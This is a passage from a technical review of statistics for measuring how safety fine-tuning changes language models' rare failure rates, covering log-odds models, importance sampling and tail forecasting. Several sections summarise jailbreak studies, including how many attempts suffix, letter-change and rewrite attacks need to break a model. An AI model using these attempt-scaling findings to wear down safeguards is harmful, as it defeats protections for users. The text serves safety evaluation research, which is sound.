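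One remedy is to mix several Beta curves. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit up to four and choose the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They tested this on 104 combinations of a model and a mathematics or science benchmark, with 80 recorded answers per question as the reference. They used five answers per question to predict two measures of performance over 60 attempts. The average error ranged from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points across the three groups of benchmarks, compared with 13 to 15 points when they put the observed rates directly into the formulas.

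Those benchmarks measure successes, which are far more common than failures of a safety-trained model. With five answers per question, the criterion also selected a single Beta curve every time on the largest group, which had 3,600 questions. Five answers may be too few to reveal a separate cluster. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates once the number of answers reaches the number of attempts of interest.

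### A paired log-odds model

The beta-binomial model describes each version's distribution but does not link a prompt's failure probability before fine-tuning to its probability afterwards. A paired model does, on the log-odds scale:

log-odds after = shift + slope × log-odds before + residual

The log-odds of failure before fine-tuning vary between prompts with standard deviation s. The residual is the part of fine-tuning's effect on a prompt that departs from the general pattern, and it varies between prompts with standard deviation r. The failure counts for both versions are binomial, as in the previous model.

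A slope of 1 with little residual is a mean shift. A slope below 1 means that the worst prompts improved more than the others, relative to the average. But the slope alone does not determine the final spread, which is

spread after = √(slope² × s² + r²)

The table starts from a spread of 2 and follows prompts that began 4 above the average log-odds:

| Slope | Residual r | Spread after | Where those prompts end, on average |
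|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 above the new average |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 above |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.0 | 2.8 above |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.0 above |

In the third row, the original worst prompts moved towards the average, but other prompts took their place and the overall spread didn't change. A list of prompts known to defeat the old model would become less useful, but a search for new prompts would find about as many bad ones as a plain mean shift would leave. Variance compression depends on the ratio of the two spreads, not on the slope, which describes how particular prompts changed.

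The shift is the predicted log-odds of failure after fine-tuning for a prompt that used to fail half the time, which may be far from typical. Even with a shift of zero, a slope of 0.7 means that a prompt that used to fail 1% of the time would fail 3.9% of the time after fine-tuning. Subtracting the average from the "before" log-odds makes the shift describe an average prompt instead.

A straight line cannot represent tail clipping that affects only the worst prompts. To test for it, the analyst can let the slope change above a failure probability chosen in advance, or fit the line to the other prompts and compare its predictions for the worst prompts with their results after fine-tuning. The second approach uses the baseline recommended earlier.

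Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide the general machinery for fitting such models. HiBayES is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for multilevel models, in which answers belong to prompts, prompts to topics, and so on. It models each yes-or-no answer through its log-odds instead of averaging first, and estimates for groups with little data borrow from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues argue that averaging first discards the variation between repeats and tends to produce overconfident results. The slope fits naturally into this framework. If every prompt has its own starting log-odds and its own change, then

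slope = 1 + Cov(starting log-odds, change) / s²

A negative covariance, where prompts with higher starting log-odds change by more in the downward direction, gives a slope below 1.

Bowyer and colleagues also propose a paired statistical model, in which the two language models' hidden scores on each question can be correlated. This can improve a comparison of means. However, it assumes the same spread of scores for both language models and uses only one answer per question, so it cannot detect whether fine-tuning compresses that spread.

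### Why noisy rates flatten the slope

A much simpler analysis would plot each prompt's observed failure rate after fine-tuning against its observed rate before, and fit a line. The line would be too flat. If the "before" values contain random noise, ordinary regression estimates not the true slope but

true slope × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Statisticians call this attenuation bias. Noise in the "after" values makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

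For failure probabilities that follow a Beta distribution, the fraction is exactly n/(n+α+β). If each model answered every prompt five times on Monday and five times on Tuesday, with no fine-tuning in between, regressing Tuesday's rates on Monday's would give an expected slope of 0.56 for the uneven model and 0.05 for the even one. The true slope is 1 for both, because no prompt's failure probability has changed. The lower slopes are the result of regression to the mean, and converting the rates to log-odds first does not correct this.

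The remedy is to fit the counts from both versions in one model that treats each prompt's true log-odds before and after as unknown. The fit then accounts for how imprecisely five answers measure any single prompt. Another approach splits the "before" answers to each prompt into two random halves. Because the halves have independent noise, their covariance estimates the true variance, and the analyst divides the covariance between "before" and "after" by this estimate. On the probability scale, this works with as few as two answers per prompt from the earlier model, but the result can be very noisy.

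A few tests can avoid the sampling noise. When the first token of a multiple-choice answer determines the verdict, Miller recommends reading that token's probability directly from the model, which would give p for each prompt without sampling. This does not work if the model reasons before it answers, or if the provider does not reveal the probabilities.

### Dividing a fixed number of answers

How many answers per prompt does it take to detect a slope of 0.7? In a hypothetical population of harmful requests, the model fails on a typical request 50% of the time before fine-tuning, and the log-odds of failure have a standard deviation of 1 across requests. Fine-tuning reduces the typical failure rate to 20%, with a slope of 0.7 and a residual of 0.5. The developer can collect 2,000 answers from each version of the model.

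A large-sample formula for a noise-corrected slope gives an approximate answer. Let u² and w² be the average noise variances of a prompt's observed log-odds before and after, and b the true slope. Then

variance of the estimated slope ≈ [(s²+u²)(r²+w²+b²u²) + b²u⁴] / (K s⁴)

The noise variance for one prompt is about 1/(n p(1−p)). Averaging over this population gives u² ≈ 5.3/n and w² ≈ 8.2/n. The last column of the table is the chance that a test at the 5% level would distinguish the slope from 1:

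| Division of 2,000 answers per version | Uncorrected slope if the true slope is 1 | Standard error of the corrected slope | Chance of detecting a slope of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.65 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 100 prompts, 20 answers each | 0.79 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 40 prompts, 50 answers each | 0.90 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 20 prompts, 100 answers each | 0.95 | 0.14 | 59% |
| 10 prompts, 200 answers each | 0.97 | 0.18 | 40% |

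Only the first two divisions reach the conventional 80%. Beyond about 20 answers per prompt, extra answers help less than extra prompts, because the residual varies between prompts and only more prompts can average it out. But 2,000 prompts with one answer each would not identify the slope at all, because that design cannot separate the variance between prompts from sampling noise.

The second column shows the apparent slope when an analyst ignores attenuation. With ten answers per prompt, a pure mean shift produces an apparent slope of 0.65, which looks like stronger compression than the real effect the test is meant to find.

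These figures come from a formula, not a simulation. The formula is least reliable in the top row, where a typical prompt has only about two failures after fine-tuning. It is too optimistic in the bottom row, where ten prompts are too few for a normal approximation. Before spending money on answers, a developer should simulate data from the planned design, fit the model to each simulated dataset, and count how often it detects the slope.

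Detection is much harder when failures are rare. If fine-tuning reduced the typical failure rate to 1% instead of 20%, the same formula suggests that a test with 100 prompts would need about 200 answers per prompt from each version, ten times as many, for roughly the same chance of detection. Most of the noise would then come from the fine-tuned version, so collecting 360 answers per prompt from it and 40 from the earlier version would raise the chance from about 85% to 91% without increasing the total number of answers.

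### Measuring the worst prompts

A slope summarises all the prompts, including those that hardly ever fail. To describe the top of the distribution, the developer can also estimate the share of prompts with a failure probability above a threshold such as 20%.

Counting the prompts whose observed rate reaches the threshold gives poor estimates when n is small. In the uneven model, 2.8% of prompts have a true failure probability above 20%, and in the even model almost none do. With five answers per prompt, a single failure gives an observed rate of 20%, so the count would include 6.9% of prompts in the uneven model and 9.4% in the even model, which ranks the two models in the wrong order. A fitted distribution gives a better estimate of the share if its shape is about right. Fitting a single Beta curve, a mixture and a normal curve for log-odds shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed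 shape.

Another measure is the mean failure probability of the worst 5% of prompts, which is conditional value-at-risk applied across prompts. To avoid counting bad luck twice, the analyst picks the worst 5% using half of each prompt's answers and measures their failure rate on the other half. These are the expected results for the uneven model with ten answers per prompt, split into two halves of five:

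| Mean failure rate of the worst 5% | |
|---|---|
| On the half used to pick them | 32% |
| On the other half | 19% |
| True value | 25% |

The second figure is an unbiased estimate for the prompts picked, but some of those only looked bad by chance, and some of the worst prompts were missed. On average, sample splitting therefore gives a figure at or below the true value for the worst 5%. Using more answers per half narrows the gap. Averaging over many random splits reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

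To find out what happened to the prompts that used to be worst, the developer can pick them using half of the earlier version's answers, then compare the other half with the fine-tuned version's answers to those prompts. Picking a separate worst 5% for each version shows whether the tail as a whole improved. The two results can differ for the same reason as in the third row of the slope table. If one version has more answers, the developer should still use the same number from each to pick the worst prompts, because using more answers for one version would make its picks more accurate.

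### Severity scores quantile by quantile

With graded severity scores, the analyst can sort each version's scores and compare them at matching positions, such as median with median and 90th percentile with 90th percentile. The shift function gives the difference, after minus before, at each position. If fine-tuning made every answer milder by the same amount, the function would be a flat line below zero. If it made only the worst answers milder, the function would stay near zero and drop at the highest percentiles.

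The percentiles given earlier from Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment are three points on such a function. Safety fine-tuning lowered their classifier's score at the median but raised it slightly at the 90th and 99th percentiles, so a comparison of medians alone would have missed the increase.

Judging whether such differences are real requires error margins, which widen towards the extremes. In a set of 700 scores, only about seven lie above the 99th percentile. A 95% interval for that percentile runs from roughly the 13th-highest score to the second-highest, so the estimate depends on a few prompts. A bootstrap that resamples prompts, keeping all of each prompt's answers from both versions together, gives a margin for each quantile. If the analyst plans to look for a change anywhere along the curve, the margins should form a simultaneous band, wide enough to contain the entire true curve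 95% of the time. Separate 95% margins would produce false alarms somewhere along the curve much more often than 5% of the time.

Refusals make the shift function harder to interpret. If 90% of answers score zero both before and after fine-tuning, the function is zero over most of its length, and any fall at the top may come from extra refusals. A second shift function for compliant answers only can help, although, as noted earlier, those answers may come from different requests before and after fine-tuning. The shift function also compares two distributions without following individual prompts, so it should be used alongside the paired model, not as a replacement.

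Many judges use only a few levels of severity, so many scores are tied at the same quantile, and it's clearer to compare the share of answers at or above each level. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a Bayesian model for graded answers that gives an interval for each such share, and proposes adding samples until the intervals are narrow enough. It also advises declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, that rule amounts to a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. It also ignores the gain from pairing.

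### Recent study designs

Several recent studies have collected data that could support these analyses, although they mostly report averages. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) study whether training data can predict which kinds of misbehaviour fine-tuning will cause. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets, some deliberately flawed and some harmless. For each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, they asked 200 multiple-choice questions, sampled 20 answers to each at temperature 1, and averaged the answers into one rate of misaligned choices.

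Their decision rule requires a p-value below 0.05 on a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the questions by the size of their change and compares the ranks of rises and falls. It also requires the rise to exceed the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The test correctly treats the question as the unit, and the second condition guards against changes that any fine-tuning would produce. But a rise concentrated on ten questions can have the same average as one spread over all 200. The design has enough data to tell these cases apart. In the imaginary population above, 200 prompts with 20 answers each would detect a slope of 0.7 about 99% of the time. The detection rate would be much lower for models that rarely choose the misaligned option.

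Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also study fine-tuning that makes models worse. They compared eight models before and after training on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour and ten answers to each free-form prompt. They express each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

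A Δ of 1 means that the model misbehaves every time after training. The scaling matters for deception because the models already misbehaved 46% to 70% of the time before training and had less room to get worse.

This scale has the wrong reference point for safety fine-tuning. Dividing the odds of failure by 50 gives a Δ of −0.96 for a behaviour that began at 50% but −0.01 for one that began at 1%, though the mean shift in log-odds is the same. Dividing the change by the starting rate would work better for falls, and log-odds treat rises and falls alike. Domingues and colleagues also report the unscaled rates, so readers can recalculate the changes on another scale.

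They compute error margins with a bootstrap that resamples test items, which is the right unit for uncertainty about the items. The intervals can be very narrow. For Gemma 3 12B, the average Δ is 0.220, with an interval from 0.213 to 0.225. But as they point out, they trained each model only once on each dataset, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

A study can also pair its results by random seed, the number that determines which examples and wordings it draws. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test whether models can predict their own behaviour, for example whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. For each of five seeds, they draw 25 examples from each of four datasets, then average the results across seeds. Subtracting a model's score before training from its score afterwards, seed by seed, removes the variation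 due to which examples each seed drew, provided both versions get the same ones. But five seeds give only five differences, so a 95% interval must extend 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96. Pairing by example would use the same data more fully.

Zeng and colleagues also face a changing baseline. A model whose answers change after 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change, so they subtract the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall rate of change. Training can alter that rate, and therefore the score a model can get without any skill. Comparing raw scores before and after training would then mix this change in the baseline with any change in skill.

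## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

All the designs so far rely on counting failures, which safety fine-tuning makes scarce. About ten failures are enough to estimate a prompt's failure probability to within a factor of two. If the prompt fails once in 100,000 answers, collecting ten failures takes about a million answers, and a hundred such prompts would take 100 million.

Researchers have tried to avoid drawing so many samples by extrapolating from a few attempts to many, by sampling failures from a less safe version of the model, and by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test to riskier ones outside it. An early paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated how often prompts from a specified distribution would make a model choose one particular token. Importance sampling, the technique behind the second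 approach (explained below), worked better there than extrapolating from a fitted distribution of logits. Later methods deal with whole answers to realistic requests.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Feng and colleagues call their extrapolation method SABER. It starts with a beta-binomial fit to a modest number of attempts per harmful request, which gives the parameters α and β. When the number of attempts N is large, the exact formula for the share of requests that have not yet failed simplifies to

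Share not yet failed ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. With α = 0.5, for example, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the share by a factor of ten.

The value of α depends on the requests that hardly ever fail. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α. After N attempts, requests with p well above 1/N have almost certainly failed at least once, and those with p well below 1/N almost certainly haven't. The requests that haven't failed are therefore roughly those with p below 1/N, and their share is proportional to N^(−α). The rest of the distribution affects only the constant of proportionality.

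These are the fitted values for three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the two judges in the study:

| Attack | Fitted α | Cut in survivors from ten times as many attempts | Failure within 1,000 attempts | Prediction from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model writes suffixes | 0.16 | 1.4-fold | 75.2% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters | 0.37 | 2.3-fold | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Trained model rewrites the request | 0.99 | 9.8-fold | 99.97% | 99.7% |

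The first two rows show why random alteration overtook the suffix attack after 15 attempts, as described earlier. The suffix attack has a much smaller α, so extra attempts help it less. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when α is small, although they write the opposite at one point.

The predictions in the table use a version of the formula that starts from the observed share of survivors after n attempts:

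Survivors after N attempts ≈ survivors after n attempts × (n/N)^α

This avoids using the fitted constant, which is less reliable if the distribution isn't exactly a Beta. Feng and colleagues tested it on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests as a reference, then drew 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts.

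The abstract reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points, and the introduction reports 1.25. The 12 errors listed in the results average 1.66, which supports the abstract's figure. Putting the observed failure rates directly into 1 − (1−p)^N gave an average error of 12.04 points.

The average error is smaller than it might have been because in half of the combinations more than 97% of the requests failed within 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error. The worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. This six-point error overstates the number of requests that did not fail by about half. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, one was exact and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate risk.

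Smaller samples still gave useful predictions. With 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the average error in predictions for 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on 95% of requests was 466, and the true number was 484. For another attack, the prediction was 382 and the true number was 320. Both predictions used 200 attempts per request, so the extrapolation was short.

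Extrapolating much further would depend on requests that the sample cannot distinguish. After 100 attempts, a request with p = 0.00001 looks the same as one that can never fail. The Beta distribution has no separate group for requests that can never fail. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that adds one, but a short test can't reliably measure what share of requests belongs to it. In their data, the Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that nearly always or nearly never failed.

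### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Importance sampling gets failures from a less safe variant of the model and corrects for how much more often the variant produces them. Let π(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a prompt, and q(x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all possible answers, the tested model's failure probability is

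p = Σ π(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

p = Σ q(x) × [π(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The tested model's failure rate equals the average of [π(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the variant. To estimate it, the developer samples k answers from the variant, scores each failure as π(x)/q(x) and each safe answer as zero, and averages the k scores. The estimate is right on average as long as the variant can produce every failure that the tested model can.

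Suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 answers, the variant fails half the time, and every failure is 5,000 times as likely from the variant. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Half of the variant's answers are failures and the rest count as zero, so the average is 0.0001, which is the tested model's failure rate. With 500 answers from the variant, the standard error would be about 4.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be as precise.

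Angell and colleagues achieved a much smaller reduction, needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Real failures have unequal weights, which makes the estimate noisier. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate over a long answer.

For example, suppose that failing answers have 300 tokens and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A given precision then requires about 20 times as many failures as it would with equal weights. If the standard deviation per token is 0.2, it requires about 160,000 times as many. In that case, a few very large weights raise the average far above nearly all the others. A small sample will probably miss those few and give an estimate that is much too low.

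The ideal variant would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model's failures. Every weight would then equal p, so a single answer would be enough. Building this variant would require already knowing the failures, so Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the prompts to search a family of less safe variants for the one closest to the ideal. They further reduce the variation in weights by blending the variant with the tested model, or by letting the tested model write the later part of each answer. Tokens from the tested model have a ratio of 1 and add no noise.

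Angell and colleagues tried the method on 313 harmful requests with five safety-trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. Estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers per request mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. In their experiments, 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also tested two of the models on harmless leading questions to estimate how often the models flattered the user or made up facts. The method helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

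This comparison can't verify the smallest reweighted estimates, some of which are as low as five in a trillion. A request that fails once in 1,000 answers produces about ten failures in 10,000, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.00018, apparently a misprint.) Direct estimates are less precise for rarer failures, and Angell and colleagues leave out requests with no failure in 10,000 answers. A request with a failure probability of 0.00001 would therefore stay in the comparison only if it happened to fail at least once, and its direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

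Importance sampling also requires the probability of each token in an answer under both models, and building Angell and colleagues' variants requires the model's weights. A developer has both, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't. For models that reason before answering, the importance weight also has to include every reasoning token, which would probably make it more variable. Angell and colleagues provide formulas for reasoning models and multi-turn conversations but tested neither.

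### Mixing two models' logits

A less safe variant can also serve as one end of a path between two models. At each token, the software computes

mixed logit = a × tested model's logit + (1 − a) × variant's logit

and samples from the result. At a = 0 the answers come from the variant, and at a = 1 they come from the tested model. A method called logit path extrapolation measures the failure rate at values of a where failures are common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to a = 1. If the failure rate were 30% at a = 0.5 and 3% at a = 0.7, for example, the line would reach about 0.1% at a = 1.

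The earlier example with two possible first words gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the log-odds of "Sure" would be exactly linear in a, and they nearly equal log p when p is small. For whole answers, the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold for other models.

On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B, this method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling. The task was to take harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and distinguish those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 answers from those it would not. This measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their failure probabilities. The ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. The 30-fold reduction is therefore not directly comparable with the 10- to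 20-fold reduction reported by Angell and colleagues.

The estimate may be too low if the tested model fails through different outputs than the variant does. Suppose that the tested model gives one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and another once in two million. If the variant produces only the rarer kind, failures along the path will be mostly of that kind, and the line will lead to an estimate near one in two million, about 21 times too low. Taking more samples would not correct this. Importance sampling also has trouble here, but if the variant occasionally produces the more common kind, the large weight on that answer corrects the estimate. A possible remedy is to limit how far the mixture can raise any token's probability above the tested model's, so that the variant's failures can't crowd out the tested model's own.

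The version of a model from before fine-tuning could serve as the less safe variant if it fails often enough on the same prompts. The developer would then already have the models at both ends of the path.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) continues such a path past the fine-tuned model instead of stopping there:

amplified logit = logit after + γ × (logit after − logit before)

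Here γ is a positive number that sets how much to exaggerate the effect of training. The aim is to find rare behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With γ = 0.3, one in 30 was harmful. When the share of bad advice was varied, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

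Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused the same harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After the full round, it complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts.

Goodfire points out that these amplified rates are not estimates of the real ones. In one experiment they were 10 to 300 times higher, so a developer can't recover the real rate by dividing by a fixed factor. After successful safety fine-tuning, amplification should mostly exaggerate refusals. Any harmful behaviour that became more common under amplification would suggest that fine-tuning had made some failures more likely, which an average could hide.

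### From tested prompts to the worst untested one

The methods above apply to prompts the developer already has. After release, a model will receive prompts that no test included, and some will probably have higher failure probabilities than any tested prompt. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these probabilities will go.

They convert each test prompt's failure probability into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

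which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the share of prompts above a high threshold falls off in a simple way, so that its logarithm is roughly a straight line against the score:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Solving for n instead gives an estimate of how many prompts have a failure probability above a chosen threshold.

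Suppose one prompt in 100 has p above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.01. At these two thresholds, −log p is 6.9 and 4.6, so it falls by a third when prompts become ten times rarer. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 has p above 0.046 and one in 100,000 has p above 0.13.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They generated 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information for each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of undesired behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that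 fits a normal curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecast depends on ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot. Measuring their failure probabilities also takes many samples. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which they could compute from the model's logits without sampling. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing this with their estimates of the full failure probability. Using failure rates observed in a few answers would make the forecast too high because of regression to the mean.

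### Three sources of forecast error

The line fits best when the worst prompts in the test resemble the worst prompts after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study what happens when they don't. They split the error in the forecast of the highest score as follows:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is random noise that arises because the true rarity of the top test prompts is unknown. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method assigns the riskiest prompt a rarity of one in 1,001, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. This tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. A different rule for assigning rarity could remove this bias but not the noise. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a factor that depends on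 how quickly scores rise towards the top.

The curvature term appears when the tail is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The occupancy term covers kinds of prompt that are absent from the test but present after release. It is never negative, so it can only lower the forecast. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, for example, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of each set. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contained none, its top scores came entirely from milder attacks, so the forecast could be too low even if the line fitted those scores well.

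The remainder becomes negligible in large tests if the tail is close enough to a straight line. It stays comparable in size to the rank term for some other tail shapes, such as a power law or the tail of scores with a fixed maximum.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They based the score on the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the worst case for all 11 models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

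This is worse than the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. One possible reason is that they generated all the requests about a substance from the same instruction, whereas real prompts cover many subjects and are more likely to include kinds that a small test misses. Both studies mostly scored a particular word or sentence rather than all harmful answers, so neither gives a general error rate for the method.

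Safety training does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that lowering every prompt's score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. The fitted line and the actual worst scores would both move down, so the forecast would fall along with the real risk, but the worst scores could still lie above the line.

Forecasts of the worst case could be more misleading if safety training is uneven. Suppose fine-tuning makes failures 100 times rarer on every common kind of prompt but leaves one rare kind with a failure probability of 0.5. A forecast based on a test that missed the rare kind would show a much lower worst case, but the real worst case would still be 0.5.

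### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test set and measure its squared errors on the highest scores in the deployment set. Training then adjusts the model to reduce those errors.

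A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of the training signal that would lower a prompt's risk score.

They tested it on a game in which a model must not reveal a secret password, using 33 passwords to train Qwen3-0.6B and seven others to test it. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to reduce the risk scores, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude.

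The results were more mixed in a second setting, where an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for reward reduced it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first training runs ruined the models' ordinary replies. A second version of the method keeps each score close to its original value and limits how much training can narrow the spread of the top scores. This version reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

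A method can make the tail more predictable without clipping it. In a version of the password game with a stricter instruction to keep the secret, both methods improved the forecast, but they changed the tail differently. The main method lowered the highest probability of a leak by 44.5 orders of magnitude and the median by 29.7, so the worst prompts improved more than the typical prompt, as in tail clipping. The gentler method lowered the highest probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude and the median by 6.2, so the typical prompt improved more than the worst.

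The score considered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have achieved a lower score without becoming safer. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model revealed it in none. These experiments show that training designed to reshape the tail can do so, but not that ordinary safety fine-tuning does. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the main sets of prompts were artificial.

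### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Of these methods, importance sampling is best suited to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. It estimates the probability of failure on each fixed prompt, so a developer can apply it to both versions and fit the paired log-odds model to the estimates. The fit should account for the uncertainty in each estimate to avoid attenuation bias. If the earlier version fails often enough for direct sampling, only the fine-tuned version needs importance sampling.

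For a fair comparison, the less safe variant must cover the ways each version fails. If fine-tuning changes the wording or content of the remaining failures, a variant that worked well for the earlier version may rarely produce them. The estimate for the fine-tuned version will then usually be too low, and fine-tuning will look more effective than it was. The developer should choose a variant for each version separately and compare the results from two different variants. The average weight over all answers, including safe ones, should also be close to 1, because the tested model's probabilities add up to 1. An average far below 1 means the sample has missed answers the tested model would give. The sample can still miss failures when the average is near 1, because failures are too rare to affect it much.

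Logit path extrapolation also gives an estimate for each prompt, but the estimate is accurate only if the line is straight all the way to each version of the model. If the line bends differently for the two versions, the resulting error will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

SABER doesn't need access to the weights, so an outside tester can use it on both versions of the model. It compares whole sets of requests without tracking individual ones. A pure mean shift that divides all the odds by 50 leaves α unchanged, and once N is large, the fine-tuned model needs about 50 times as many attempts to reach the same share of failed requests. If the log-odds after fine-tuning are a linear function of those before, with a slope of 0.7 and no residual, α is divided by 0.7, rising for example from 0.37 to 0.53.

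A change in α is therefore evidence about variance compression only among requests that rarely fail. It would not show an improvement in the worst requests. The comparison also assumes that the power law holds for both versions over the extrapolated range. If fine-tuning makes failure impossible on some requests, the formula for the fine-tuned version has to include the share of such requests.

The method of Jones and colleagues can compare the worst prompts each version is likely to meet, provided that the test includes the same kinds of high-risk prompt as deployment and the tail is nearly straight for both versions. The second condition is hard to meet even if fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount, because the score ψ is not a log-odds scale. Prompts with p = 0.1 and p = 0.001 have scores 1.10 apart, but dividing the odds of both by 50 reduces the gap to 0.57.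 The slope of the fitted line can therefore change even when the variance of the log-odds does not, so a developer should convert the forecasts back to log-odds before comparing them.

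## Errors from judges, decoding settings, training runs and prompt sets

Importance sampling can estimate a failure probability of one in a million, but the estimate depends on how the judge defines failure. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, most of the failures counted will be the judge's mistakes. Decoding settings, random variation between training runs and the choice of prompts can also change the measured tail, and sampling more answers per prompt won't correct any of these errors.

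### False alarms and missed failures

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe answers it flags. For a prompt with failure probability p,

Observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1−p)

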